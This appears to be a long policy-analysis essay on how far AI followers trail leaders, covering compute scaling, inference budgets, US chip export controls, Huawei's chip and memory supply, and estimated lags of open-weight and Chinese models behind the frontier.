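Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text two models would have to predict before an ideal judge could be 95 percent sure which was better. With the losses in the table, that is about 13 tokens near the peak and 30 after ten years. They take the increase as a sign that the models are becoming harder to tell apart, though 30 tokens is only a sentence or two.

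Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, a model completes each one correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then succeeds with probability p^n. If it gets 99 percent of steps right, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task the model can complete.

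*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this calculation to argue that shrinking gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that the model never corrects a mistake, though real models sometimes correct theirs.

It reverses the result for the two imaginary developers. Once errors are rare, a model's error rate is roughly proportional to its avoidable loss. The follower's avoidable loss is 1.2 times the leader's after one year and 7.2 times after ten. In year 10, the leader could therefore complete tasks about seven times as long as the follower could, even though the difference in loss is smaller than in year 1.

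### Which measures converge?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Gundlach, Lynch, Thompson and two colleagues, works out when a follower with a flat budget eventually matches a leader whose budget grows exponentially. If a measure has an upper limit, the leader's advantage shrinks to nothing in the long run because both developers approach that limit.

If a measure has no upper limit, the leader's advantage disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That function grows so slowly that raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 operations increases it by only 0.69. The leader therefore stays ahead or pulls further ahead on nearly any unlimited measure that people use.

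Many abilities can be measured either way:

| Ability | Measure with a limit (converges) | Measure without a limit (need not converge) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines in the success rate (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Playing chess | Share of games won against a given opponent | Playing strength |
| Completing long tasks | Chance of completing a one-hour task | Longest task completed half the time |
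| Behaving safely | How often a model misbehaves | Expected harm, if each failure does more damage as models improve |

Beating humans at chess is a solved task. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Chess programs still get stronger with more compute, but someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from running one on a supercomputer.

Packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii is more open-ended, because nobody knows the best solution. Getting the sum from 1 to 2 is trivial, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve set a new record by raising it from 2.634 to 2.635, a 0.04 percent increase that would be invisible on most charts. The sum has an upper limit, so followers' scores will converge with the leader's. But someone who wants the record gets nothing from almost matching it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* sets such winner-take-all rewards aside, because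 they depend on who is ahead rather than on how far ahead.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is probably the most widely used of the measures without a limit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

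*Two AI Metrics Diverged* extends this trend for a leader and has a follower with a flat budget move along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. The constants given in the paper produce these results:

| Years since they were level | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
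| 7 | 400 hours | 9.5 hours | 99% | 87% |

In the paper's illustration, which it does not present as a forecast, the follower is catching up on one-hour tasks even as the leader's time horizon grows from five times the follower's to more than forty times. Customers with one-hour tasks have less and less reason to pay for the leader's model, but those with ten-week tasks have no alternative.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tests how the time horizon depends on training compute in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same methods at several sizes. A power law fits well over about four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor. On this measure, the leader doesn't get less and less from extra compute.

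The largest models fell somewhat short of the trend. Whitfill and colleagues suspect this is because Meta trained the large Llama models on no more data than the small ones, and correcting for this improved the fit. They don't consider the evidence decisive, since it covers only two model families and includes some sign of levelling off.

If they are right, the leader has to keep raising its compute just as fast to maintain this pace. Using OpenAI's projections, in which spending growth slows after about 2028, they estimate that models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

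### What compute buys if the models are equally good

Even if a follower matches the leader's model, the leader still has more chips and can use them to run more copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run millions of copies at once.

The leader can also let each copy reason for longer, but it can then run fewer copies, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out. If each copy uses 100 times as much compute, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. A leader with ten times the follower's chips can run ten times as many copies, or give each copy ten times as long to think.

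Extra copies of an AI model aren't subject to the diminishing returns of the scaling law. Ten times as many copies can do ten times as much work, as long as there is enough useful work to do. This is why Lennart Heim, in a RAND commentary, expected the American advantage in chips to matter even once Chinese models caught up, though he warned that the United States could still squander it.

A leader can also use its chips for research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that how fast algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments. In their equations, a leader that always has ten times as much compute for experiments as a follower eventually improves its algorithms at the same rate as the follower. Its algorithms stay more efficient by a constant multiple, but only if its discoveries stay secret. As Barnett's count of innovations showed, many useful experiments have needed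 very little hardware, so the multiple may be small.

### How much does longer reasoning help?

Suppose a leader and a follower have the same model and are competing to write the fastest version of a program. The leader has enough compute for ten attempts and the follower has enough for only one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the leader wins ten times out of eleven. With 100 attempts, it would win 100 times out of 101.

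*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves that this holds for any task in which the attempts are independent and their scores don't tie. The leader may win by a tiny margin, so the result matters most when only the best answer has any value. When any correct answer will do, the follower's single attempt may be enough.

Liu and colleagues also gave four AI agents 14 open-ended problems and let them use up to 100 million tokens on each. All four kept improving. Early on, they gained more by continuing than by making separate attempts, but later they gained less. On one packing problem, dividing the tokens among three sessions worked better than one long session or ten short ones.

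Newer models may make better use of long sessions. In *Infrathon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run than with several shorter runs totaling the same computing time on all six engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only three.

McFadyen and her colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured what larger token budgets add on more conventional tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than these tests usually allow:

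| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

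The returns to extra compute depend strongly on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference to medical advice, while ten times the budget helped a good deal in mathematics. But the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely. The two software tests already had large budgets, and the researchers increased those much less.

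On FrontierMath, the two oldest models soon stopped improving as they used more tokens, while the later ones generally kept improving. A leader with both a better model and more chips may therefore be able to use more tokens and also gain more from each extra one.

Even when average scores keep rising, much of the extra computing time is wasted. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 long research and engineering tasks. On a typical task, 83 percent of the models improved during the first period measured, but only 48 percent did during the last. A rule for stopping unpromising runs saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by only 2 to 3 percent. A follower short of chips could use such a rule to get more out of them.

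Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two models continue whenever they tried to stop early. Beyond about 12,000 tokens, they began to lose more correct answers than they gained. But the models were fairly small and had to keep going on problems they might already have solved, so the result is weak evidence about how a leader's best model would do on a month-long project.

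A follower can also use run-time compute to make up for a weaker model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a smaller model can outperform a larger one on hard reasoning problems if it uses its run-time compute well. The leader can do the same with its larger model, and it has the compute to run that model for longer on hard, open-ended problems.

The leader's advantage at run time may thus last longer than its advantage in the models themselves, where there is plenty of valuable work or only the best answer counts. Run-time compute also creates differences between customers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the earlier AI market to Coca-Cola, which is the same drink for a president and for a homeless person. He thinks this is no longer true of AI, and points out that OpenAI had introduced a subscription at ten times the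 usual price.

A follower can rent chips to run its model, or release the model and let customers run it on their own chips. This helps a company that is short of chips, but it does much less for a country that is short of them, because the company's customers there draw on the same limited supply.

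## What happens to a follower that cannot buy the newest chips?

A country that cannot buy the newest chips has to use older ones or make its own. The Soviet Union tried to make its own by copying American ones. In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet chip specialist, came home from a year in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, told Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" within three months. Chris Miller tells the story in *Chip War*, and CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes what happened next.

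Manufacturing the circuit was harder than drawing it. It took more than 300 steps, and a team of 250 people had to learn all of them from scratch. Pilot production took until 1965, and full production began only in 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments had started mass-producing the original.

If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about 11-fold in seven years. If it doubles every year, as Moore described in 1965, it grows 128-fold. With two-year doubling, a copier that takes d years to reproduce each new chip stays behind the newest chips by a factor of 2^(d/2). That factor doesn't grow as long as d stays the same, but the copier can't get ahead, because it can't copy a chip until someone else has made it.

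In practice, copying became harder. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), in *Chip War*, a review of Miller's book, explains that as Western chipmakers came to rely on specialised suppliers of equipment and materials, the Soviets had to import more things to copy a leading chip. Western governments tightened their export controls in response. Flamm also thinks Miller overlooks the learning curve. The cost of making a chip falls as a company makes more of them, so the companies that started first kept a cost advantage.

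People from the Soviet industry remember it differently. Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, say that engineers there sometimes copied Western samples but could never copy them exactly, because Soviet materials and equipment were different. By their account, Zelenograd was zero to three years behind the world's best between 1964 and 1980. Intel released a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974, and the Zelenograd company Angstrem followed in 1975. Both released 64-kilobit chips in 1979. They argue that the decline began around 1980 because the country had too few factories, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to mass-produce chips and had little capacity left to try out new processes.

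One of the two worked for Angstrem, so they may be generous. But American intelligence was also divided over Soviet chips. The CIA was dismissive, while the National Security Agency was more respectful, especially after it found sophisticated keystroke recorders hidden in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Flamm suggests that the Soviet military got the chips it needed at very high cost, and that civilian industry suffered most.

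The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) blamed the Soviet lag on problems that had little to do with the pace of chip progress. Factory managers cared more about meeting quotas than about quality and had little reason to take risks, and design institutes sometimes produced designs that the factories couldn't make. Asia Times adds secrecy and a purge of Jewish engineers after 1964, and puts the lag at seven to ten years by the late 1980s.

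The Soviet case shows that a design can be easy to obtain but very hard to manufacture in large numbers, which is also China's main difficulty today. It can't show how much damage Moore's Law does by itself, because so many other causes were involved.

### How fast does the lag grow?

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. According to Scharre, officials said they would keep this threshold constant as chips improved. A constant threshold gets stricter every year, because the chips China can buy stay the same while everyone else's get better.

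The earlier lag formula needs only a small change to cover this. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows at rate g, of which h comes from better chips. The follower raises its spending just as fast and has equally good algorithms, but always buys the same old chips, so its effective compute grows at g − h. If the two start level, the follower reaches the leader's level of year t after a further L years, when

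(g − h)(t + L) = gt

which gives

L = ht / (g − h).

The lag therefore grows by h / (g − h) years every year. At the 2024 rates, h is 0.33 and g is 2.18, which gives 0.33 / 1.85 = 0.18 years, or about two months, every year. After a decade, the lag has grown by 21 months. Current rates give nearly the same result (0.40 / 2.20).

For this follower, hardware progress makes catching up harder. The denominator, g − h, is the growth from spending and algorithms, so faster chip progress raises only the numerator. If chips improved 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, the lag would grow by more than four months a year instead of two.

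Two months a year is still rather little, because the follower in this calculation matches the leader's spending growth. A follower with a flat budget and no new chips can rely only on better algorithms. At the 2024 rates, its wait to match the frontier grows by (0.33 + 0.86) / 0.99, or 1.2 years, every year, compared with 0.65 years for a flat-budget follower that can buy new chips.

The result also changes if the follower gets every new chip, but d years late. Its hardware disadvantage then stays constant, and so does its lag, at hd / g. With chips four years behind in price-performance and everything else equal, a follower would trail by about seven months at current rates. A follower stuck with 2020 chips has the same hardware in 2024 as one whose chips are always four years old, but it is in a much worse position because its disadvantage keeps growing.

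### Scharre's projection for 2027

Scharre made a similar calculation in 2024 for what he calls "hardware-restricted actors". He assumed that the controls worked perfectly and that the restricted developer got no better chips after 2020. Since price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, the developer would miss 3.3 doublings by 2027 and pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same computation. Scharre still expected it to reach the frontier's capabilities only two to three years late.

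These figures are compatible because algorithms improve faster than chips. The compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, so 3.3 halvings take 28 months. After that, the restricted developer can train an equally good model for what the leader originally paid.

| Year | Cost penalty for using 2020 chips | Time for algorithms to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.9× | 8 months |
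| 2024 | 3.7× | 16 months |
| 2025 | 5.2× | 20 months |
| 2027 | 10× | 28 months |

The delay in the table grows by four months a year, twice as fast as in the formula above, because the restricted developer never spends more than the leader originally did. If it raised its budget along with the leader's, it would make up for a tenfold penalty in 15 months.

Scharre's examples make the restricted developer's position look somewhat better than his assumptions allow. He says that better algorithms alone would cut the cost of matching a $1.5 billion frontier model of 2026 from over $10 billion to about $50 million in four years. At the rates he assumes, they would cut it to about $200 million. Reaching $50 million would also require better chips, which he assumes this developer cannot get.

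The cost penalty seems to be smaller than Scharre projected. In a 2026 report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the company's best new chip and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, while Scharre's method gives a penalty of about seven times for 2026. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work. Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger in practice, because its software uses the chips less efficiently. Scharre said that his penalty was an upper bound and that China's own chips might narrow the gap.

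Algorithms may also have improved faster than Scharre assumed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, a tenfold penalty delays the follower by one year instead of 28 months. Parrack describes an American lead of a few months, which fits the faster rate better, though Chinese developers have never been as restricted as Scharre's hypothetical developer.

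Scharre's least realistic assumption, which he called naive, was that a restricted developer could make up for worse chips by buying more of them. Chinese developers can't buy enough chips at any price, because export controls also cover the machines and memory that China needs to make them.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips with a combined computing capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with a combined capacity of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's capacity would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

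Chris McGuire had already reached a similar conclusion in late 2025 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations. He calculated a median case and a high case, in which he doubled Huawei's estimated production to be safe.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips, McGuire's median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's AI chips, McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
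| Huawei's AI chips, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | no estimate |
| Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's, McGuire's high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is as high as McGuire's high case, so his median case was probably too low. This hardly affects his argument, since Huawei's share is tiny either way. In the high case, Huawei's production at least doubles every year, but its share still falls because Nvidia is also making more chips and each generation is much faster than the last.

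The research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China's factories. McGuire cites its estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, contained two. Those dies would be enough for 750,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it didn't have enough memory. If Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is right, Huawei obtained far more memory than SemiAnalysis expected.

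#### Slower chips

Huawei's Ascend 950, its main new chip for 2026, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, and the chip due in late 2028 should come close to one that Nvidia introduced in late 2024. That would leave Huawei about four years behind, as it is now. Nvidia's performance lead grows even though the time lag stays the same, because its chips now improve more in four years than they used to.

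Much of the difference comes from manufacturing. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

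Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets 70 percent of its small phone dies to work would get only 12 percent of dies the size of Nvidia's to work. Low yields probably explain why Huawei made the Ascend 950's dies much smaller than the 910C's. McGuire says the new chip is slower than the old one, and suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the 910C's dies. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC.

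Huawei plans in the long term to stack layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will try this on phone chips first and expects to use it in an AI chip in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

#### Too little memory

For now, memory supply limits Huawei more than SMIC's chip manufacturing does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

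If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing capacity in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI divides this gap into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing capacity | about 200× | about 100× |

China can solve most of its memory problem and still be far behind, because Nvidia does more with each gigabyte as its chips get faster. Even if China's production of high-bandwidth memory grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

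These ratios again correspond to fairly modest lags. If two developers had equally good methods and one always had 25 times as much compute, it would be 15 months ahead at current rates. With 100 times as much, it would be 21 months ahead. Chinese developers are in a better position than this because they don't depend entirely on Huawei.

### Ways around the controls

The easiest way around the controls has been to buy the chips they allow. After the first ban, Nvidia designed weaker versions of its chips for China, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. Scharre reports that Nvidia sold about 100,000 of these chips before the government banned them too, in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, a much weaker chip.

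On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for sale to China. The administration had declined to allow a version of the newer Blackwell chip. Approval doesn't guarantee sales, because Beijing can block imports, as it did with the H20. McGuire thinks Beijing blocked the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

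The H200 is roughly as fast as an H100 but has faster memory. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. They would provide more than three times the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year, and more than McGuire thinks China could make before 2028 or 2029. A US decision on whether to allow such sales could matter more to Chinese developers in the short run than anything SMIC or CXMT does.

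McGuire writes that Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips through cloud providers, though American rules bar them from owning the chips. A restricted follower that rents the newest hardware becomes a poorer follower instead, and its lag no longer has to grow by two months a year. Renting depends on the United States continuing to allow it, and Scharre wrote in 2024 that Washington seemed to be considering restrictions.

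#### Smuggling and stockpiles

Huawei has relied heavily on components it was not supposed to get. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of processed silicon from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei this way over two years. Chinese firms also bought more than ten million stacks of HBM before the ban took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

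A stockpile helps a follower for a while, but like any fleet of old chips, it soon becomes small compared with the leader's capacity. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile that matches it today will equal only 6 percent of it in three years.

Smuggling can continue after the stockpile is gone, though nobody knows how much memory is smuggled. Epoch AI guesses that smuggled memory will go into about 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but calls this estimate highly speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, Epoch AI estimates that its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

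Epoch AI's calculation covers memory for Huawei's chips. A Chinese developer would benefit more directly from smuggled, finished Nvidia chips, because it would also get Nvidia's faster processors and better software.

#### Connecting more weak chips

Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting many of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei already sells a system with 384 chips and plans to ship one with 8,192, called a SuperPoD, in late 2026. On paper, a SuperPoD is as fast as about 17 of Nvidia's current 72-chip systems.

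In a system this large, distant chips have to share connections and may wait for data. The software has to keep chips that communicate a lot close together, and Huawei's software is still immature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. These systems let a developer use scarce chips better on one big job, but they don't increase the country's supply of chips. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its own systems.

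#### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Ethan Chiu, a student of global affairs at Yale, warned in Freethink that the bans could backfire by making China invest more in its own industry. He also pointed out that China is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was, with a far larger economy and a less centralised industry that relies less on copying.

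Some of this investment is already visible. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from using 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for stacking chips, rose from 27 percent in early 2025 to 45 percent at the end of the year. The export controls don't cover most of the machines needed for stacking two layers, which may be one reason Huawei chose that approach.

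Huawei's software could improve in a similar way. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI companies keep finding its weaknesses. Chinese developers will do the same for Huawei if the controls force them to use its Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest, but says the process has barely begun. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

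### Should the United States keep the controls?

McGuire thinks China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only clear American advantage. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. McGuire expects large sales of H200 chips to help Chinese developers catch up, and to let Chinese cloud companies build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

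The administration approved H200 sales to China partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make the controls less useful. Estimates from both McGuire and Epoch AI suggest that Huawei won't be a serious competitor in the next few years, because it can't supply enough chips to replace Nvidia in China, let alone compete with it around the world.

The argument that controls speed up China's own chip industry is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the 2030s. But China's government was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, and it would probably continue if the controls ended. Selling Nvidia chips to China would reduce demand for Huawei's, but it would also immediately give Chinese developers more computing power. Anyone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive will think the added computing power matters more than the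 reduced demand for Huawei's chips.

Another objection is that the controls achieve too little. Scharre concluded that they would delay a given capability by a few years at most, and noted in 2024 that Chinese developers could download open-weight American models. The controls therefore fail if a government wants to keep a capability from China permanently, but a delay of a year or two may be worth having if it wants time to prepare.

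Flamm notes that Miller thinks people overstate how much Western export controls slowed the Soviet Union, yet calls such controls potentially devastating for China. Flamm wonders what changed. One possible answer is that so few suppliers remain that a handful of governments can cut a country off much more thoroughly than they could in the 1960s. By Flamm's figures, about three dozen companies made leading-edge chips in 2001, when a factory cost $2 billion. Only three do now, and a production line costs about $15 billion.

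## How far behind are followers in practice?

By the formula for a steady compute ratio, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should trail by about 11 months, and one with a hundredth by about 21. Most measured lags are shorter. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. The best Chinese models were six to eight months behind the best American ones. These measured lags all depend on which tests people choose and how they convert scores into dates.

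### From a score to a date

Several of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models.

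The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6 points. The best closed model that day was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so the capability gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

The time lag is harder to measure, because no leading model scored exactly the same as Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and the next frontier model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 153.5 on 18 November. scaling01 describes three ways to handle such jumps. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months, and counting from GPT-5 gives eight and a half. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores. A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro gives a lag of about seven months.

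Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. These numbers don't seem to match, because at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with an older leader. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. Six months is therefore the better figure to compare with the formulas, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

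### Are open models getting closer?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its later estimates. The table adds one from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Individual benchmarks | About a year | Epoch AI |
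| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The drop from a year to three months must come largely from the change in method rather than from open models catching up, because the second estimate is an average that begins in January 2023 and so covers much of the same period as the first. The later rows don't show open models losing ground either, since most of them measure different skills. Only the two general ECI estimates are easy to compare, and they differ by one month and one point (the gap was 7 points in October 2025).

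On cyber tasks, open models seem to have narrowed the gap with closed ones. UK AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. One would expect a longer lag on longer tasks if small differences in reliability add up.

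Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They distinguish three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose a set of tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

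Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which closed model is counted as the first of its era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agentic tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The result for the early era is even more doubtful. By this method, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. But on the ECI, the same Llama model was almost level with GPT-4o, which was then ten weeks old.

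Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the lag was holding steady at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine months. A steady lag fits the ECI data better than one that halves in every era.

### Chinese and American models

Since 2023, every model that set a new record on the ECI has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is longer than the average lag of open models, partly because Meta often had the best open model until 2024. Since then the best open models have mostly been Chinese, so the two lags are now similar.

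The US government tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, though still behind the leading American models. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

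Followers can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable, as happened in cyber security. UK AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Such a jump barely changes the backward-looking lag at first, because the lag can grow by only one month per month.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that Moonshot released in July, with the best American models. In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. In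 a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

Newer reports disagree even about the rough size of the gap. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in early October that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* found a much larger gap on Artificial Analysis' index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points, 28 percent less than the 65 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

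Anthropic's newer model and changes to Artificial Analysis' tests, which hurt the Chinese models, explain some of this. But the two percentages were never comparable, and neither measures the lag in months. A three percent difference may correspond to a long lag if the test includes easy questions that every good model answers correctly. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate of three to six months and expects the lag to reach as much as nine months.

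### Meta and Mistral

Chinese developers have the excuse that they can't buy the best chips. Western followers can, and some have done worse.

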